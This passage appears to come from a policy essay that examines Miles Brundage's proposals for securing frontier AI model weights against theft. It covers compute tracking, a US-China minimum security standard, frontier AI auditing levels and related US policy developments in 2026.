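Protection also limits who else gets the model. Most countries and all criminal gangs lack the scale and skill to build a frontier model, but some of them might manage to steal one. A few copies might be enough to plan a serious attack. A rival can't distil a model that a company keeps for internal use, which strengthens Banerjee's case for guarding unreleased models.

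Brundage's two arguments are compatible because he would contain only the few systems that need it, and in *AI is a Liquid, Not a Solid* he wants society to prepare for the rest to spread. He compares developing frontier AI in today's companies to storing acid in a bathtub.

But Brundage's case for coexistence depends more on his argument that China can catch up on its own than on weak security. If every American company reached SL5 tomorrow, theft would no longer be much of a reason to avoid a race, and some officials might take this as permission to speed up. His argument about China catching up would still apply. Weak security mainly means that the United States has less time than its lead suggests.

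### Should the United States lock down and try to win?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, saw the same security gap in 2024 but reached a very different conclusion. He thought American companies were close to handing China the secrets of superhuman AI, and that they could stop this only with government help. He wanted isolated data centres, strict vetting, secure rooms for all research staff, and constant break-in tests by the NSA or a similar body. He argued that a company acting alone might not accept 10% slower research, but that the country would be much better off keeping 90% of its speed than letting China steal everything.

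Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to win the race, partly for the sake of safety. A lead of one or two years would let it be careful at the most dangerous stage, while a lead of one or two months would force it to rush. Brundage could accept most of this, including the need for government help. But Aschenbrenner expected American companies to be years ahead by default if they kept their secrets, which looks too optimistic given how close Chinese models are now. Aschenbrenner could reply that they are so close because of leaks and distillation.

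A lot depends on whether AI that automates AI research could turn a lead of a few months into a decisive one. Brundage accepts that such AI might give the United States dramatically better models, but he thinks China would be very powerful even in second place. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the same collection, argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to protect a country's cities from nuclear retaliation. If missile defences became much better, for example, an enemy could try to smuggle small nuclear devices in instead. A nuclear-armed country that came second would therefore still be dangerous to invade.

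### Would a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the collection, thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when countries can't tell what their rivals have built or what they intend to do with it. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises under deep uncertainty. Faster development would shorten this period. AGI could then help governments simulate a crisis and see how an opponent might interpret a move.

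Kreps's argument only works if rivals can see roughly how far the others have got, for example from published tests, computing power and electricity use. She admits that a country that opens up while its rival doesn't could end up worse off. The collection's editors add that competition may make openness less likely, which is a serious problem for the idea of racing towards clarity. Her case for speed is weaker than her case for openness. She expects full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, but if Brundage is right that it is much closer, the uncertain period is already short and there is less to gain from shortening it further.

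Some people who work on AI risk think theft could calm a race. It is a crude way to find out what a rival has, but a country that can steal its rival's best model doesn't have to guess how good the model is and assume the worst. A leader that expects others to catch up immediately also has less reason to rush.

Others reply that stealing a model differs from counting a rival's missiles because the thief gains the capability as well as information about it. A country that steals a model able to do AI research can use it to build the next one. Each side might then think the other was months away from overwhelming power, and neither could safely slow down to test its systems. For models that can do AI research, this seems the stronger argument. A developer could instead let its rival question a model under supervision without handing over the weights, but it would be very hard for the rival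 to tell whether this was the developer's best model.

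## What does Brundage propose, and what has been tried?

Weak security may leave the United States less time than its lead suggests. Brundage wants the country to respond by improving security and agreeing on rules that make hurrying less necessary. In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* (June 2025), he writes that governing frontier AI takes standards for what counts as "safe and secure enough", incentives for companies to follow them, and evidence that they do. For weight theft, the standard might be SL4 for models that can automate AI research, with fines for companies that fall short and outside audits to check compliance. A standard is of little use if companies can't meet it at a bearable cost, so Brundage also wants joint work on the technology.

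### Secure chips and data centres

Brundage's most ambitious plan is a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, where many countries jointly pay for and run expensive instruments. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, written around the time of Donald Trump's return to office, he imagines companies and countries pooling resources in one civilian project. Over time, it would become the world's leading AI developer and share the benefits widely.

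He sums this up as the "5-4-5 Plan". The project would first reach level 5 on RAND's scale for protecting weights, then level 4 on a scale of AI safety, and finally level 5 on a scale of AI capabilities, each the top level of its scale. Security comes first because reckless people would otherwise probably steal whatever the project built. Brundage wants governments and companies to work urgently towards level 5 security even if nobody sets up the project.

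Much of this work concerns confidential computing, which couldn't yet protect a full-size model when Brundage wrote. Many AI companies wanted chips that could, but they had little bargaining power with Nvidia because its chips were in such high demand. Brundage therefore thinks governments will have to push chip companies to provide this protection. In his post on security doomers, he suggests offering them tax credits and promising to consider such security features when awarding government contracts.

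The biggest data centres aren't very secure, and the secure ones that governments run are presumably much smaller. One of Brundage's ideas is a joint venture in which several companies share a site, its power supply and its guards, but keep separate chips.

If the US government were closely involved, the NSA might run the regular break-in tests that Brundage wants on the chips, the data centres and individual AI projects. He worries that the NSA's role could turn the project into a tool of the national security state, or make it look like one, but he sees no better way to make it truly secure. NSA testing would also complicate his hope that China might join, since Chinese officials would have good reason to distrust a site whose weaknesses the NSA knew.

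Brundage proposes a trial of compartmentalisation to protect algorithmic secrets. This is in tension with the rest of the plan, which is supposed to make progress by combining what different companies know. He accepts that compartmentalisation may go too far, especially if it stops outsiders from trusting the project. In that case the project would have to rely on having more computing power than anyone else.

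The main objection is again that strong security slows research. *Implications of the AI security gap* argues that this includes safety research, which would be a serious problem for a plan whose second step is to speed up safety research. Brundage replies that security should slow research less with practice. For example, single sign-on, which lets an employee use one login for many services, made work both safer and easier. He also expects a project far ahead of its rivals to have time for safety work, but the project would get that far ahead only once many of the leading companies had joined.

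To get companies and countries to join the project, Brundage suggests starting small. One company might commit 1% of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then go up to 3%. Companies and countries could also sign commitments that take effect only once enough others have signed. He admits that the project could become an ineffective bureaucracy or concentrate power dangerously, and that he doesn't know what to do about military AI. It might also fail like the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear energy. The security work avoids most of these problems, because a government can pay for better chips and data centres without merging anyone's research.

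### A minimum standard shared with China

In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Brundage proposes that the United States and China agree on a minimum level of security for the most capable AI projects, perhaps the top five to ten. They could do this while remaining rivals, because neither wants a terrorist group or a smaller state to steal a frontier model, whoever built it.

Brundage goes further and suggests that the United States and China might each want the other to be secure even against their own attempts to break in. He compares this to nuclear command and control, the systems that let leaders launch nuclear weapons and prevent anyone else from doing so. Each country might occasionally want to break into the other's system, but on the whole would rather it were robust. There is some precedent for helping a rival with security, as the United States and Russia worked closely to lock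 up nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union collapsed.

The comparison is weaker for AI because a thief can use a stolen model, whereas breaking into a rival's nuclear command system in peacetime doesn't give a country any more weapons. The country that is behind has the most to gain from theft and so the least reason to agree.

Brundage suggests that neither country may be able to secure its models alone. If secure chips are hard enough to design, finding their flaws may require researchers everywhere to examine published designs. Both countries would then have good security, or neither would. This is plausible for chips, but a country can vet its staff and guard its buildings without its rival's help. It could also keep secret any flaws it finds in a shared chip design.

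Brundage doesn't say which RAND security level the minimum should match. A standard like SL3 would keep out criminal gangs, and the US and China could both accept it while continuing to spy on each other. SL5 would require each country to give up its best chance of stealing the other's models. The lower standard is therefore much easier to agree on, but it would do little to stop China from taking an American model.

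### Checking and enforcing the rules

Each country would also worry that the other was cheating. Brundage wants to start by tracking computing power, because only a few companies can make advanced chips and the equipment for them, and large data centres are hard to hide. A chip can also do only so many calculations per second, so inspectors who know how many chips a company has can work out the most computing it could have done and compare that with what it says it did.

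If a company has 100,000 chips and can show what 95,000 of them did all year, any hidden project used at most 5,000 chips. Brundage calls the unexplained computing "dark compute" and thinks an agreement could work if there were little enough of it.

Chip tracking could reveal a secret AI project, but it can't show whether anyone is guarding the weights properly. Inspectors would have to examine the networks, access rules and staff to find that out. Brundage also lists limits on the tracking: a country can use chips in a data centre abroad, it is hard to tell what a chip is being used for, and a better algorithm gets more out of the same hardware.

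Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection, think traditional arms control is poorly suited to AI. Civilian and military AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example by requiring separate hardware. Brundage hopes that researchers can develop checks that reveal little except whether someone has broken the rules. In the meantime, he suggests joint safety research, visits to each other's laboratories, and advance notice of major model releases. But in another June 2025 post, he used the crisis over Iran's nuclear programme to argue that an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency wouldn't be enough to prevent international crises.

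To encourage countries to comply, Brundage would make access to new chips, chip design tools and large cloud services depend on passing the checks. A country that broke the rules or left the agreement could lose its supply, and the seller might remotely switch off the chips the country already had. Other penalties could include tariffs, financial restrictions, cancelled visas and a full trade embargo. Countries that complied could get early access to some of the commercial benefits of AI.

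The threat to withhold chips will weaken as China makes more of its own. Tracking chips could still work, because advanced chip factories will probably remain expensive and easy to see. A hacker could also try to use a remote off-switch, and Brundage says such a system would need careful design to avoid unacceptable privacy and security problems.

In extreme cases, Brundage would allow a coalition to threaten military action. This looks a lot like the pre-emptive war he warns about. He says the difference is that the coalition would be responding to a breach of a clearly defined standard, but a country that had never accepted the standard probably wouldn't accept that distinction.

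Brundage would prefer a federal law that fines American companies for breaking specific safety and security standards and encourages them to report mistakes honestly. He would add pressure from insurers, investors and government buyers, since a company that isn't afraid of a lawsuit may still care about its insurance premiums.

### Outside audits

In *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)* (May 2025), Brundage argues that checking whether a company's defences are as good as it claims requires looking at the whole company. Security depends on habits such as installing software updates quickly and keeping work accounts off personal phones, which a test of one model can't reveal. He also warns of "the Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose vehicles behaved differently during emissions tests. Inspectors who suspect cheating have to find out whether the company is showing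 them the real system.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) turn this into a detailed proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Auditors would examine four kinds of risk. One is information security, including the theft of weights and the sabotage of models. In their example, a company protects its public service well but leaves its stored weights exposed, so an auditor who tested only the public service would miss the bigger danger.

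AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, rate how much confidence an audit's results deserve. RAND's levels rate the defences themselves, so a very thorough audit could earn a high AAL and still find that a company's security is terrible.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors do | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Test one system from outside and read some internal documents | Anything the company hides; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
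| AAL-2 | Months | Get partial access to the inner workings of models; read internal records; interview staff across the company | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Get full access to all models; monitor continuously; examine any system or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
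| AAL-4 | Continuous | Use several independent teams; inspect without warning; take chips apart to look for tampering | Completely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the front. In January 2026 they wrote that AAL-1 was achievable and that they expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They suggested that if serious investment began soon, AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They think verifying an agreement between the United States and China may eventually require AAL-4.

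The recommended levels provide only limited assurance against theft by states. AAL-2 can catch basic security failures, but auditors directly check all the important parts of a company's security only at AAL-3 and above. Even AAL-4 mainly establishes that the defences are what the company says they are. Finding out whether they would stop a state also requires a standard like RAND's and skilled people trying to break in.

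Auditors could also make a company easier to steal from. At AAL-3 they can examine every model's internals, and the lead auditor may bring in many subcontractors, any of whom a foreign intelligence service could hack or recruit. An unredacted report on the company's weaknesses would also help a thief.

In the Berkeley post, Brundage had already called checking a model's safety without compromising its security a key challenge, and said he was considering starting an organisation to work on this and related issues. The 2026 paper suggests letting a few auditors see the most sensitive material on site under strict confidentiality agreements, or having AI summarise it so that they never see the original. It also points out that companies share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and people they hire to test their security. These precautions should work reasonably well for documents.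 Full access to models is riskier, although auditors could work inside the company's facilities without taking a copy of the weights.

Auditors may also go easy on the companies that pay them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, with a separate body to check the auditors. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

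### What has been tried?

Outside auditing is the proposal that has advanced furthest, at least in what companies have promised. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord on AI safety. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report from December, says the companies have agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also promised to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

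The announced terms don't mention the theft of weights. The auditor's job is to "monitor model safety", and the controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". An auditor might look at weight security anyway, but the terms don't require it.

The terms also leave open how much access the auditors will get, so a company might be able to satisfy them with an audit no deeper than AAL-1. The promises are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The companies can also hire their auditors a month before their own minimum standards are due. In Brundage's terms, they are arranging the evidence before settling the standard, and the incentive is weak. The incentive could become stronger, because the White House was considering giving the accord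 legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

Brundage and colleagues judge that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all fully cover information security as a type of risk, though covering a risk doesn't mean requiring a particular level of protection. SB 53, as signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they secure their unreleased weights and lets the state fine them for breaking their own published rules, but it doesn't specify which attackers they must stop. The EU code asks companies to name the attackers they are defending against, who must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. A company can follow either SB 53 or the EU code without promising to stop a foreign intelligence service.

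The federal government has no published equivalent. In August 2026 it and several AI companies reviewed a framework for evaluating new models, but it kept the text secret. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called that decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's June blueprint is closer to the federal law Brundage wants. It would turn recent and pending state laws, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, into national rules and then override the states (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). Unless Congress added to them, the national rules would presumably let companies choose which attackers to defend against, as SB 53 does.

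In September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China. The two governments could use it to discuss a minimum security standard, though the subject would be awkward because American agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American models that same month. Brundage notes in his chapter that Washington and Moscow set up their nuclear hotline only after the Cuban Missile Crisis. He wants governments to agree on AI standards before a crisis happens.
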